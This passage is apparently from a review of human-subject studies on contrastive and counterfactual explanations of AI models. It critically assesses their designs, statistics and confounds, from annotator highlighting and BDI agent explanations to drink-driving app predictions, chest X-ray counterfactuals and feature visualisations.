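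This conclusion is stronger than the agreement scores can support. Suppose one person marks eight words in a 40-word biography as evidence, and another marks only four of those eight. The second person has left out half the evidence, but kappa is still about 0.6 because both left the other 32 words unmarked. People could therefore drop half their reasons when given a foil, and the scores could still fall in the range the researchers found. The comparison does show that people who answered different questions disagreed no more than people who answered the same one.

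The result is also compatible with everyone explaining contrastively. The guidelines for both groups listed the five possible occupations, so people given the plain question could have compared a surgeon with the other four. They would then mark any word that separates a surgeon from at least one of the others, which would usually give a longer list than the words that separate a surgeon from a physician. But they would also mark more words if they had no foil and simply listed everything typical of surgeons, so we can't infer which they were doing from the difference between eight words and four. Researchers could find out by keeping the plain question and changing the list of occupations. If people mark "medical degree" when the alternatives are lawyer and teacher, but not when they are nurse and physician, they must be using the list as a set of foils.

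The instructions may also account for some of the shortening. The researchers told people in the contrastive setting to mark only words that supported the stated occupation and not words that fitted the foil. They also gave these people five practice examples and excluded those who agreed poorly with the others. So the shorter lists show that people can leave out shared features when asked, but not that they would do so unprompted.

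Highlighting is a coarse way to record an explanation because people can only mark words that are there. A good reason to call someone a physician rather than a surgeon might be that the biography never mentions surgery, but an annotator can't highlight that. This could be one reason why agreement was lowest for physicians, although Eberle and colleagues attribute it to a lack of distinctive keywords. They also warn that the highlighted words show how people justify a label they were given, which may differ from how they would have reached it themselves.

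The researchers compared the human highlights with feature attributions from three families of language models. They calculated ordinary attributions for the chosen label's score and contrastive attributions for that score minus the foil's. For film reviews, the two were nearly identical (kappa of 0.99), as expected with only two labels. For biographies with five possible occupations, their correlation was still about 0.9 in RoBERTa models, but between 0.38 and 0.62 in T5 models. Across all the biographies, neither set matched the human highlights noticeably better than the other.

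Contrastive and ordinary attributions differed more when a model gave similar probabilities to its top two labels, particularly in RoBERTa models. These are presumably also the cases where people most want to know why the model chose one label over the other. An experiment that mostly uses easy cases, or labels as different as dentist and psychologist, could therefore miss much of what a foil adds. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with hundreds of closely related labels might give different results.

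Research on category learning also supports the idea of an implicit foil. In *Contrastive Constraints Guide Explanation-Based Category Learning* (Chin-Parker and Cantelon, 2017), participants explained why an item belonged to a category. According to Besch and Gerstenberg, the participants' explanations implicitly contrasted that category with another, and this contrast affected how well they learned the categories and applied them to new cases. This is consistent with the reading that annotators who were asked a plain question used the other occupations as foils. It is also one of the few results that connect contrast with learning as well as with what people say. But the participants came up with their own explanations, and people who read a finished explanation from an AI may do much less comparing.

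Explaining by contrast can also lead people to miss useful patterns. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, in *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, point out that someone who asks why Alex rather than somebody else ate the cake will look for differences between people, not between foods. In their study of 340 adults, predicting an outcome as accurately as possible required noticing more than one kind of pattern, such as one in who acted and another in what they acted on. Committing to one contrast made participants less likely to discover the other patterns.

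Someone who studies the lender's model by asking about only one foil could likewise overlook the missed payments. Asking about several different foils might prevent this, but the explanation would no longer be short.

### Choosing between a short answer and a full one

Even if people explain things to each other by contrast, they may want a different kind of explanation from a machine. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested this with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that choose actions using explicit goals, plans and facts about their situation. These agents' reasons are already readable, so the explanations don't depend on the kind of approximation used for neural networks.

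Winikoff treats the foil as a filter on the full list of reasons. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was not in her office. The answer to why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's has only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own. If the question states no foil, the program keeps any reason that would be relevant to at least one possible foil. This would explain why the annotators in the biography study marked more words when they had no foil.

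Across 1,000 randomly generated plans, the longer the full explanation was, the more the contrastive one shortened it. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length. Winikoff expected people to prefer the shorter explanations and trust the system more after reading them.

The experiment had three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. People saw a full explanation of each action, a contrastive explanation, or no explanation. Afterwards everyone saw both explanations for all six scenarios and said which they preferred. Winikoff analysed 104 of 161 responses. People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full explanations in two, and had no clear preference in the other two.

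| Action | Reason in the contrastive answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes the ingredients by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| Drone moves towards a charging station | It was not at the station | Full |
| Drone gives supplies to a first responder | It is with the responder and holding undelivered supplies | No clear preference |
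| Drone moves towards the depot | It is not at the depot and has no supplies | No clear preference |

In both scenarios where people preferred the full answer, the contrastive answer leaves out what most people would probably give as the main reason. The answer about the pancake does not mention that the first side was ready, and the answer about the charging station does not mention that the battery was low. Winikoff suggests that the pancake answer had the wrong foil. It explained why the robot used a spatula rather than tossing the pancake, but people may have wondered why it flipped the pancake at all. The charging answer seems to have the same problem, since it explains why the drone moved towards the station rather than charging immediately. On this account, people rejected the contrastive answers because they addressed questions people would not have asked, not because they were contrastive.

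This explanation is plausible, but Winikoff proposed it after seeing the results and did not ask people which foils they had in mind. The materials also make it hard to tell whether people were responding to contrast or to length. Only two of the six contrastive answers mentioned a foil, and the other four were just short. The full answers included unnecessary information, such as that a robot making pancakes wanted to make pancakes. In the last two scenarios, they also mentioned a task to guide the first responder, although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. A fairer comparison would include an equally short answer that gave the most important reason without a foil.

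The length problem also affects the results on trust. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive answers and 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. Both differences were statistically significant. But people who saw no explanation had median scores of 3.33 and 3.5, and neither type of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation. So contrastive answers may have increased trust slightly, or full answers may have lowered it because they were long. With about 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit over no explanation.

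Full explanations did seem to cause some doubt in the spatula and charging scenarios, where people who saw them were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who saw no explanation. Yet these were the two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. Winikoff speculates that long or complicated explanations reduce trust.

The trust results also depend on who was left in the sample. Of the 131 people who passed the attention checks, Winikoff excluded 27 because their answers to a short and a long set of trust questions didn't match. This removes some careless answers, but it also excludes a fifth of those people based on their answers about trust, the outcome being studied. The systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a mistake.

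The preference results are similar to those of Ahn and colleagues, who also found that people's rankings of explanations changed with the situation. Neither study gives designers a reason to use contrastive explanations everywhere, though they may suit some purposes better than others. Winikoff describes an earlier experiment on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not lead to significantly better understanding than ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. This fits Hilton's distinction between explaining a single event, such as a crash, and learning a general tendency.

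## Can people predict a model better after seeing counterfactuals?

Most experiments on this question use models that sort short texts or table rows into two classes. In one of the better experiments, people who saw counterfactuals predicted the model's decisions slightly more accurately than people who saw no explanation. These experiments have not clearly shown that counterfactuals work better than other kinds of explanation. Where counterfactuals did help, it may have been because they contained more information, not because they offered a contrast.

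### Testing people without giving away the answers

Hase and Bansal thought that earlier simulation tests had failed to isolate the effect of explanations, so they followed four design rules, each of which blocks a way to score well without learning anything from an explanation. One rule is to test people on different cases from the ones they saw explained, because some explanations include the model's predicted probability, which reveals its output. Three earlier studies had tested people on the same cases they saw explained. Another rule is to include a control condition, which no earlier study had done.

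The cases should also include as many where the model is wrong as where it is right. The film-review model was right about 81% of the time and the income model about 83%, so on an ordinary sample someone could predict most of the outputs just by judging each case for themselves. With a balanced sample, someone who judged every case correctly would predict only half the outputs. Finally, people have to predict the output for every case. If they could skip the hard ones, a method that explains a few cases very precisely would look better than one that is moderately useful for all of them.

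One of the five methods they tested, called Decision Boundary, produces counterfactuals. An algorithm makes many edited versions of an input and keeps those that switch the model's output. It picks the version with the fewest edits, breaking ties by choosing the one whose internal representation in the network is closest to the original's. It then applies the edits one at a time, always choosing the remaining edit that least changes the *evidence margin*, which is the positive class's score minus the negative class's. The edits that matter most therefore tend to come late. People see the original, the steps to the counterfactual (at most the last four) and the margin at each step, so they learn more than they would if they were told only what would have changed the output.

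After the students saw these explanations, their accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points on film reviews and rose by 5.3 points on income records, but neither change was statistically significant. The only method with a significant effect on either dataset was LIME, a feature-attribution method that approximates the model near a given input with a simple weighted sum. It raised accuracy on income records by 11.3 points (p = .014, meaning a change at least this large would occur 1.4% of the time if LIME had no effect). On film reviews it raised accuracy by only one point.

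The data are too imprecise to conclude that attributions work and counterfactuals don't. The 95% confidence interval for Decision Boundary runs from about −15 to +11 points on reviews and from −5 to +15 on income records. Both results are compatible with a large benefit or none, and the result on reviews is also compatible with considerable harm. LIME's interval on income records, from about 2 to 20 points, overlaps much of Decision Boundary's. The two estimates differ by six points, with a margin of error of about 13 points if they are independent. LIME's p-value of .014 is also the lowest of ten, one for each pairing of a method with a dataset. In ten independent comparisons with no real effects, at least one p-value that low would occur about 13% of the time.

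The intervals are wide because Hase and Bansal had only 39 completed or partly completed tests to divide among the ten pairings. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so they would have needed about 11 times as much data to estimate the effect of counterfactuals on income records to within three points instead of ten. The study therefore did not show that counterfactuals help, but researchers would need an interval narrow enough to rule out any worthwhile benefit before concluding that they don't.

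One test item shows how a counterfactual can fail to help. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict its output for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. Those in the Decision Boundary group had learned that the output would also be negative for "A *sappy* film, simple in *link* but *unique* with human events". This counterfactual seems hard to use, because the model might treat "teary" like "sappy", or "devoid" might be the word that matters. Across all methods, only seven of 13 responses to this item were correct after people saw explanations.

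Seeing only one counterfactual for a decision may be a bigger problem with text than with tables. Every income record includes an occupation, so what someone learns about occupation from one record may apply to the next. What they learn about a word like "sappy" may not help with later texts, because the word may never appear again.

### Predicting a drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues tested more people (127) on a simpler system, an app called SafeLimit that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, duration of drinking and whether their stomach is full or empty. In a training phase, participants predicted the app's verdict on 40 people. After each prediction, they saw the correct answer with a counterfactual, a causal statement or a plain description of the outcome, depending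 on their group. They then predicted 40 new verdicts without feedback or explanations. The explanations could not give away the answers, because participants saw them only after predicting.

Over the two phases, the proportion of correct predictions was .636 for counterfactuals, .614 for causal statements and .590 for plain descriptions. Only the difference between counterfactuals and plain descriptions was significant (p = .003), at about 51 correct predictions out of 80 compared with 47. The reported effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.22, but d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and the reported means and standard deviations imply a value of nearly 0.6. The benefit was therefore larger relative to the variation between people than the reported d implies, though four extra correct predictions in 80 is still a small gain.

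The comparison with causal statements is inconclusive. Counterfactuals were ahead by 2.2 points, and the published standard deviations imply a 95% interval from about −1.5 to +6, so the true difference could be zero or as large as the measured advantage of counterfactuals over no explanation. Warren and colleagues also report a significant trend, with counterfactuals first, causal statements second and descriptions last. But their test appears to rank the groups question by question. If so, it shows that the order was fairly consistent across these questions, not that it would hold for other people. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment and two later ones with 136 and 211 participants, concludes that counterfactuals slightly improve on causal explanations. An experiment with 127 people could easily miss an advantage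 that small.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from learning about the app. Participants could answer "don't know", which presumably counted against them because the score was the proportion of correct answers. An explanation that only made people more willing to guess would therefore have raised their scores. The lead of participants who saw counterfactuals also did not change significantly between the training and test phases, although it should have grown if they had kept learning throughout training. They may have learned most of what they could from the first few cases.

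Accuracy on questions about gender and stomach fullness did improve between the phases, about equally in all three groups. Accuracy on questions about weight, units and duration stayed roughly the same. Gender and stomach fullness each had two possible values in this study, whereas the materials included 36 different weights and 60 different durations. People seem to have learned the simpler patterns with practice, whatever explanation they saw.

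Participants who saw counterfactuals were more satisfied with the explanations than those who saw causal statements (an average total of 27.8 compared with 22.8), and they trusted the app more (26.2 compared with 20.2). People who saw plain descriptions were in between, at 25.9 for satisfaction and 23.1 for trust, and did not differ significantly from either group. So people may have disliked the causal statements as much as they liked the counterfactuals. They could already see in a table that John had drunk five units, and may have been annoyed to be told that this was why he was over the limit.

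An earlier experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) produced a similar pattern of accuracy. As Warren and colleagues describe it, people who received why, why-not, how-to or what-if explanations predicted and diagnosed a system better than people who received none, but the what-if explanations, which were counterfactual, did not help appreciably more than the others. Van der Waa and colleagues, however, found no benefit from contrastive explanations of an app that advised on insulin doses, even compared with no explanation.

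### A contrast or an extra example?

The three groups in the drink-driving experiment did not receive the same amount of information. For a man who has drunk five units, they might learn the following:

| Group | Explanation | What it adds to the case and its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Description | John was over the limit | Nothing |
| Causal | John was over the limit because he drank five units | Which feature mattered |
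| Counterfactual | With three units instead of five, John would have been under the limit | Which feature mattered, and the verdict on a second case |

By the end of the training phase, people in the counterfactual group had in effect seen the app's verdicts on 80 cases, while everyone else had seen 40. The extra cases were also unusually informative, because each differed from the original in a single feature and got the opposite verdict. So we can't tell whether the counterfactual group did better because they compared two possibilities, as the psychological theory predicts, or because they had more data. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that only the counterfactuals supplied an alternative value, but they mention this as a possible reason for the low ratings of causal statements.

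A designer who just wants users to understand a model may not care whether the contrast or the extra example helps them. Counterfactuals are a compact way to give people a well-chosen second example, which is a good reason to use them. But if the benefit comes entirely from the extra example, the experiment doesn't support the claim that people understand things better through contrast. A list of pairs of similar cases with different outcomes might work just as well.

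The imbalance is much greater in some experiments. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) tested 180 people on how confident a model was in its predictions about income or about whether employees would leave their jobs. Participants saw three people for whom the model made the same prediction and chose the one it would be most confident about. In one question, the three were identical except that one worked in service, one was a manager and one had a skilled speciality. Participants could consult tables or graphs of counterfactuals while answering. One table showed that the model's confidence for another person was 57.8% with a service job, 42.1% with a skilled speciality and 30.1% with a managerial job.

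People who saw either format scored much better than the control group (p < .005). But the control group saw only the features and the predicted class, without a confidence score, so they had almost no basis for an answer. The scoring also rewarded them for giving up, since a wrong answer lost two points and "I don't have enough information to decide" lost none. People in the other groups could often look up the answer. For features such as occupation, people who saw the tables explained about nine in ten of their correct answers by relying on the examples, without mentioning any general pattern. The result mostly shows that people can find a relevant number when it is in front of them, although Le and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals improved understanding.

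The written reasons are more informative about what people do when the number they need is missing. In one question, the model was more confident that an employee would leave if their daily pay rate was lower, and the options were 200, 201 and 247. One participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, the rate with the highest confidence in the example. This person treated the counterfactual as a case to match, when it was meant to reveal a trend. Only eight answers showed this mistake, and most people who answered correctly about numerical features noticed the trend. Others would not apply what they had seen about a sales representative to a lab technician, which was reasonable because they did not know the model was a simple weighted sum.

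The first experiment in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) comes closest to testing contrast alone. It used SafeLimit again but removed the alternative numbers. One group might read that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, and another that she was under the limit because she drank few units. Both versions give the same feature and the direction of its effect. Participants rated 16 such explanations for helpfulness and then predicted the app's verdicts on 16 new cases.

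The 177 participants rated the counterfactuals as more helpful but predicted the app equally well with either version (p = .71). The equal accuracy suggests that if counterfactuals had a real advantage over causal statements in the earlier experiment, it came from the extra values, not the wording. The higher ratings suggest that people's preference for counterfactuals does not depend entirely on the extra information. However, Celar and Byrne had no group without explanations, so both versions may have helped equally or neither may have helped.

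They also gave some participants the same task with the features renamed using unfamiliar terms from chemical safety, so that the app judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. People correctly predicted 66% of the app's judgments about drinking but only 56% of those about chemicals, where chance was 50%. The values and logic of the cases were the same, so the ten-point gap must come from what people already knew or believed about alcohol. The gap is about twice the benefit of counterfactuals over no explanation in the study by Warren and colleagues.

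Someone who knows about alcohol can predict SafeLimit's verdicts without learning anything about the app, because it doesn't normally make mistakes. Hase and Bansal tried to avoid this problem by including as many of the model's mistakes as its successes. When Celar and Byrne reversed all of SafeLimit's verdicts in a later experiment, people made fewer accurate predictions about drinking than about chemicals, presumably because they still relied on common sense. Prior knowledge can't explain differences between randomly assigned groups, but it makes a score of about 60% weak evidence of how well people understand an app.

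In another experiment, Celar and Byrne asked 173 people to imagine themselves in each new case and decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, people who had seen counterfactuals agreed with the app's verdicts more often (p < .03). Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals are more useful for people's own decisions because people often use them to learn from events in their own lives.

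However, the counterfactual group was more accurate than the causal group only when the app would have said that driving or handling the chemical was fine. It was ahead by about 15 percentage points in those cases and behind by about 8 in the others. Because there were only two possible answers, this means the counterfactual group answered "fine" more often in both kinds of case. It did distinguish the two slightly better than the causal group, but most of the difference was a shift towards answering "fine". In a real drink-driving app, this shift would be a worrying side effect, and the overall accuracy score doesn't show it.

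Researchers could test whether counterfactual wording helps beyond the information it conveys by giving two groups the same pair of cases. One group would read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. The other would see the app's verdicts on John and on an otherwise identical man who had drunk three units, with no sentence linking the two. If the first group predicted new verdicts better, the wording would explain the difference. A third group could see John and a randomly chosen case, to measure how much of the benefit comes from choosing a good example.

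### Better price estimates without better predictions

An ordinary counterfactual gives a single changed case. An algorithm can also look for a region of cases that would all have received the other output, and give people a range of values for each feature. In the loan example, the applicant might learn that any income between €34,000 and €40,000 would have brought the full loan. A range gives more information about where the model's decision boundary lies, so it should make the model easier to predict.

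Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared such ranges with single counterfactuals, feature importance scores and no explanation. Their 236 participants worked with a model that estimated Dutch house prices from ten features. A price has no opposite class to serve as the foil, so the counterfactuals showed what would have lowered the model's estimate by €50,000. The researchers chose this comparison without asking participants whether they cared about it.

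The experiment had three blocks:

- In 20 trials, people saw a house, the model's estimate and any explanation, and then estimated the true price.
- In another 20, they saw only the house and estimated both the true price and the model's output. Afterwards they saw the correct answers and any explanation.
- In the last 30, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves.

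Röber and colleagues compared the explanations between subjects, with about 59 people per group on average. They write in the methods section that they randomly assigned each person to one of the four conditions, and their analysis compares those groups. They call the design within-subjects in the abstract, but only the repeated trials are within-subjects.

In the first block, people who saw ranges estimated the true price more accurately than the control group (p < .05). The groups with single counterfactuals (p = .079) and feature importance scores (p = .163) did not differ significantly from the control group. In the last block, people who had seen ranges let the model decide more often than the control group did, but only when they could see all ten features of the house. With three features hidden, the groups were about equally likely to use the model.

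Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, although they describe the results as clear evidence that ranges are superior to the others. On the standardized scale used in the analysis, ranges reduced the error by 0.164 and single counterfactuals by 0.123. One of these reductions is just statistically significant by the conventional threshold and the other just misses it, which is not good evidence that one explanation works better than the other. If ranges are better, the extra information they contain would be an obvious reason.

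The first block is also an indirect test of understanding because people could see the model's estimate. Across the experiment, they tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the model, so an explanation that encouraged them to stay close to the model's number could have improved their price estimates without teaching them how the model worked. Their greater willingness to use the model in the last block fits this interpretation, but it also fits the researchers' view that people trusted the model more because they understood it better.

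In the second block, people had to say what the model would predict, and the groups did not differ significantly. So people who saw ranges got better at the task while the model was helping them, but not measurably better at predicting the model. The test was difficult because the model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and people had to predict a price instead of choosing between two classes. The control group also saw the model's true output after every trial, so they had many chances to learn without explanations. As with the other null results, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

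Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with none, but they measured how well people worked with advice, not how well they predicted a model. Their 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, such as what someone would probably prefer, with suggestions from a virtual agent. The counterfactual explanations gave the second most likely answer and described how the scenario would have to change to make it the best one. Each explanation therefore had a definite foil, but nobody knows whether participants had the same one in mind.

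People rated counterfactuals as more explainable than suggestions with no explanation (p = .012), but the type of explanation had no significant effect on how many questions they answered correctly, how much they trusted the agent or how often they followed its advice. Participants could not have learned to predict the agent, because the researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, without a working model, and told participants that a different agent was advising them on each question. Participants rated statements such as "I could have applied the agent's reasoning to new problems" but were not asked to do this.

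Röber and colleagues cite this experiment among those in which counterfactuals improved people's measured performance, but Silva and colleagues found an improvement only in the ratings.

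## Can people tell what an image model uses?

A counterfactual for a loan decision can list the change because a loan record has named features. With a photograph, which has only pixels, people have to work out for themselves which properties the model responds to. Counterfactuals might therefore help more with images than with tables, because people can see the relevant property change. But people are also good at spotting patterns in a set of pictures, so they may learn a lot from ordinary images sorted by the model's output.

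### Artificial animals with known biases

Sorted images were the control condition in the study by Sixt and colleagues, which used two kinds of artificial animal called Peeky and Stretchy. Both have a spine and legs made of eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs shifted inwards along the spine, and a Stretchy has that pair shifted outwards. In a narrow range between the two, the legs give no clue to the class. The researchers also linked two other attributes to the class:

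- Colour was informative when the legs were ambiguous, because Stretchies were then more likely to be red and Peekies blue. The link faded as the legs became clearer.
- Block shape was linked to the class only when the legs were clear. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, so shape added nothing to what the legs already showed.

The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class. The model trained on these images classified 96.7% of new ones correctly. It relied slightly on shape, although shape wasn't necessary for classifying the images.

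The 240 participants watched video tutorials and studied one of three displays before judging the five attributes. The control group saw a grid of 50 images, with columns running from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". A second group saw counterfactuals. The third saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as rows of example images with highlights on the regions that shared an internal pattern of activation.

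The counterfactuals came from the model itself, which was an invertible neural network. An ordinary classifier discards information, so many images can produce the same internal numbers. An invertible network φ turns an image *x* into a feature vector *z* = φ(*x*), and its inverse φ⁻¹ recovers the image from *z*. The model then computes a score *f*(*x*) = *w*·*z* + *b*, where *w* is a list of weights and *b* a constant. The sign of the score determines the class. Making a counterfactual takes three steps:

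1. Compute *z* for the original image.
2. Move it along the weight vector to *z* + α*w*, which changes the score by exactly α(*w*·*w*).
3. Run the network backwards to get the new image, φ⁻¹(*z* + α*w*).

For example, if *w*·*w* is 4 and an animal scores −2, then α = 0.5 puts it on the decision boundary and α = 1 gives it a score of +2. Each row of the display showed one animal changing in this way. Moving along *w* reaches a given score with the smallest change to the network's internal numbers, though not necessarily to the picture. The procedure does not prevent irrelevant parts of the picture from changing.

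The percentages of correct answers were:

| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | | 81% | 85% | 32% |

The researchers had predicted that counterfactuals would beat the grid, but the overall difference was less than a fifth of a question per person and not significant (p = .44). Counterfactuals helped people identify leg position (p < .001) and colour (p = .033), but made them worse at ruling out the background (p = .033). The researchers had not planned these tests of individual attributes, though they corrected for the number of tests.

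The participants' written reasons suggest why colour was hard to find in the grid. Many people expected a rule to hold for every image. One dismissed colour because "there are blue stretchy and also blue peeky animals", and most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. A row where one animal turns from blue to red as the model's output changes contains no such exceptions. Most of the animal also stays the same across the row, which is the advantage Lipton claims for a well-chosen foil.

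The background errors came from a flaw in the counterfactuals. The researchers measured the images with a separate network and found that the background changed by an average of 0.045 on the generator's scale, compared with 0.662 for leg position. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing the background change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and nine thought the change was too small to matter. They could not tell from the display how large a change had to be to matter. The size of a change was also a poor guide to importance. Block shape changed almost as much as leg position (0.624), but changing the shape alone flips the model's output only about a tenth as often as changing leg position.

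People who saw concepts did worse than they would have by guessing, so the display misled them. Calling every attribute relevant would have scored 60%. Many expected the highlights to consistently cover all of a relevant attribute, such as the legs, and nothing else, but the highlights often covered the whole animal. Colour and shape also occupy the same pixels, so a highlight can't show which of them matters.

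The scores may slightly overstate how well the counterfactuals worked. The researchers randomly assigned 80 people to each display, then excluded those whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. This removed nine people from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If a display caused some of the misunderstandings, excluding those people made it look more effective than it was.

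People who saw the grid also scored differently from study to study. In a preliminary study with 43 usable responses, they were right about colour 49% of the time and about shape 74% of the time, compared with 59% and 93% in the main study. *Two4Two* (2021) reports an earlier test in which only about half of 30 people noticed the planted biases. A better explanation therefore had plenty of room to improve on the grid.

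### X-rays that give away the diagnosis

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) found a much larger benefit. They asked 118 people, nearly all without healthcare experience, to predict whether a model would diagnose pneumonia from each of 12 chest X-rays. Depending on their group, people used a slider to fade the X-ray into a counterfactual version, an attribution map from LIME, or one from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces an output back through the network to the pixels. The counterfactual group predicted the model's diagnoses more accurately than either of the other groups, by about one and a half standard deviations.

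Most of the difference from the animal study probably comes from the task. Sixt and colleagues asked what the model used in general. Mertes and colleagues asked people to predict the model's output for an image while showing them the explanation of that output, which reveals the answer. A counterfactual moves towards the opposite diagnosis, so if the slider makes cloudy lungs clearer, the model must have predicted pneumonia. People saw the correct answer after every X-ray and could have learned this quickly. They might then have done well on all 12 X-rays without being able to predict the model's output for a new one without a slider. Attribution maps reveal the answer less easily, because they can highlight the same parts of the lungs for either diagnosis. Hase and Bansal's rule of testing people on unexplained cases would have prevented this problem.

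The control conditions were also easier to beat. No participants saw plain examples or went without an explanation, so the study can't show how much people would have learned from the X-rays and feedback alone. Pneumonia appears as cloudiness, a texture, and a map of important regions doesn't show what the model looks for there. Mertes and colleagues recommend their method mainly for problems of this kind.

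People's descriptions of the model are better evidence of understanding. After the predictions, participants wrote what they thought the model paid attention to. The counterfactual group was more likely to mention cloudiness or clearness, while people who saw attribution maps often named organs or regions. The counterfactual group differed from the LRP group by 0.85 standard deviations and from the LIME group by 0.66. However, the researchers counted cloudiness as correct because it defined the pneumonia class in the training data. They did not measure how much the model relied on it, whereas Sixt and colleagues did measure reliance on their attributes.

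This matters because the counterfactuals came from separate networks that learned to turn images of healthy lungs into images of diseased ones and back. The researchers penalised these networks when the altered image did not change the model's diagnosis, and the diagnosis did change for about 95% of test images. But the networks could still change other features that distinguish real healthy lungs from diseased ones and that the model does not use. People could then learn something true about pneumonia and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

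In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 model predictions, once with attribution maps and once with counterfactuals. Counterfactuals raised their confidence in the model's correct detections but had no significant effect on their confidence in its false alarms. That is the right pattern, but two readers are too few to say much about radiologists in general, and neither had to predict the model's output.

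### What makes a single unit respond

Some researchers have tested whether people can understand one internal unit of a network instead of its final decision. In an image network, a unit typically responds to some pattern anywhere in the picture, and its activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds. A popular way to explain a unit is to start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase its activation. The resulting synthetic images are called feature visualisations, and their advocates hope that they isolate what the unit responds to. It is harder to isolate this with photographs. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting the eyes or the whole face, which nearly always appear together.

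*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic images with a simple baseline of photographs. Participants saw images that activated a unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where chance was 50%. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay people.

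Photographs had an obvious advantage as explanations because people were also choosing between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the main purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but people may have just matched similar pictures without understanding what the unit responds to.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing this. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. They placed one patch to reduce the activation as much as possible and the other to reduce it as little as possible. People had to say which copy would activate the unit more. This is a simple form of counterfactual simulation in which people predict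 the response of a unit instead of the model's output.

Fifty people took part in each of five conditions. Participants who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Those who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time, and those who saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the key patch were right 66% or 67% of the time. Ignoring the unit and always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have given the right answer 63% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers.

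The ten-point advantage of photographs disappeared when people had to predict the effect of an edit. They may have recognised the kind of picture that activates a unit without knowing which part of it mattered. Synthetic images are meant to show which part matters, but they gave no clear advantage either. The margins of error were about three to five points, so the study could have missed a small advantage.

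Better synthetic images might change this. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar patch test with 174 people, who chose correctly more often with images from a newer method called MACO than with the older synthetic images. That result alone doesn't show that MACO images help people more than photographs do.

The high scores in the original task also depended on extreme examples. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task with 767 units from nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network, with people typically about 80% correct. For two of the networks, the researchers then replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and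 almost to chance when they were synthetic images. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, but much less about how it responds to others.

Contrast can inflate these scores as well. Borowski and colleagues found that people did better when they saw weakly activating images alongside strongly activating ones. Participants may simply have been ruling out an answer, so this improvement may not support contrastive explanation. For example, if all the weakly activating images show corn, the photograph without corn is a good guess, whatever the unit detects.

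Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this by replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for units from the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for units from ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had seemed easier to understand in the 2023 study, where people scored 83% for it and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 seems easier when those scores are measured against the new baselines. Each network therefore needs its own control condition, because people can score above 50% without useful information.

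### Learned features instead of units

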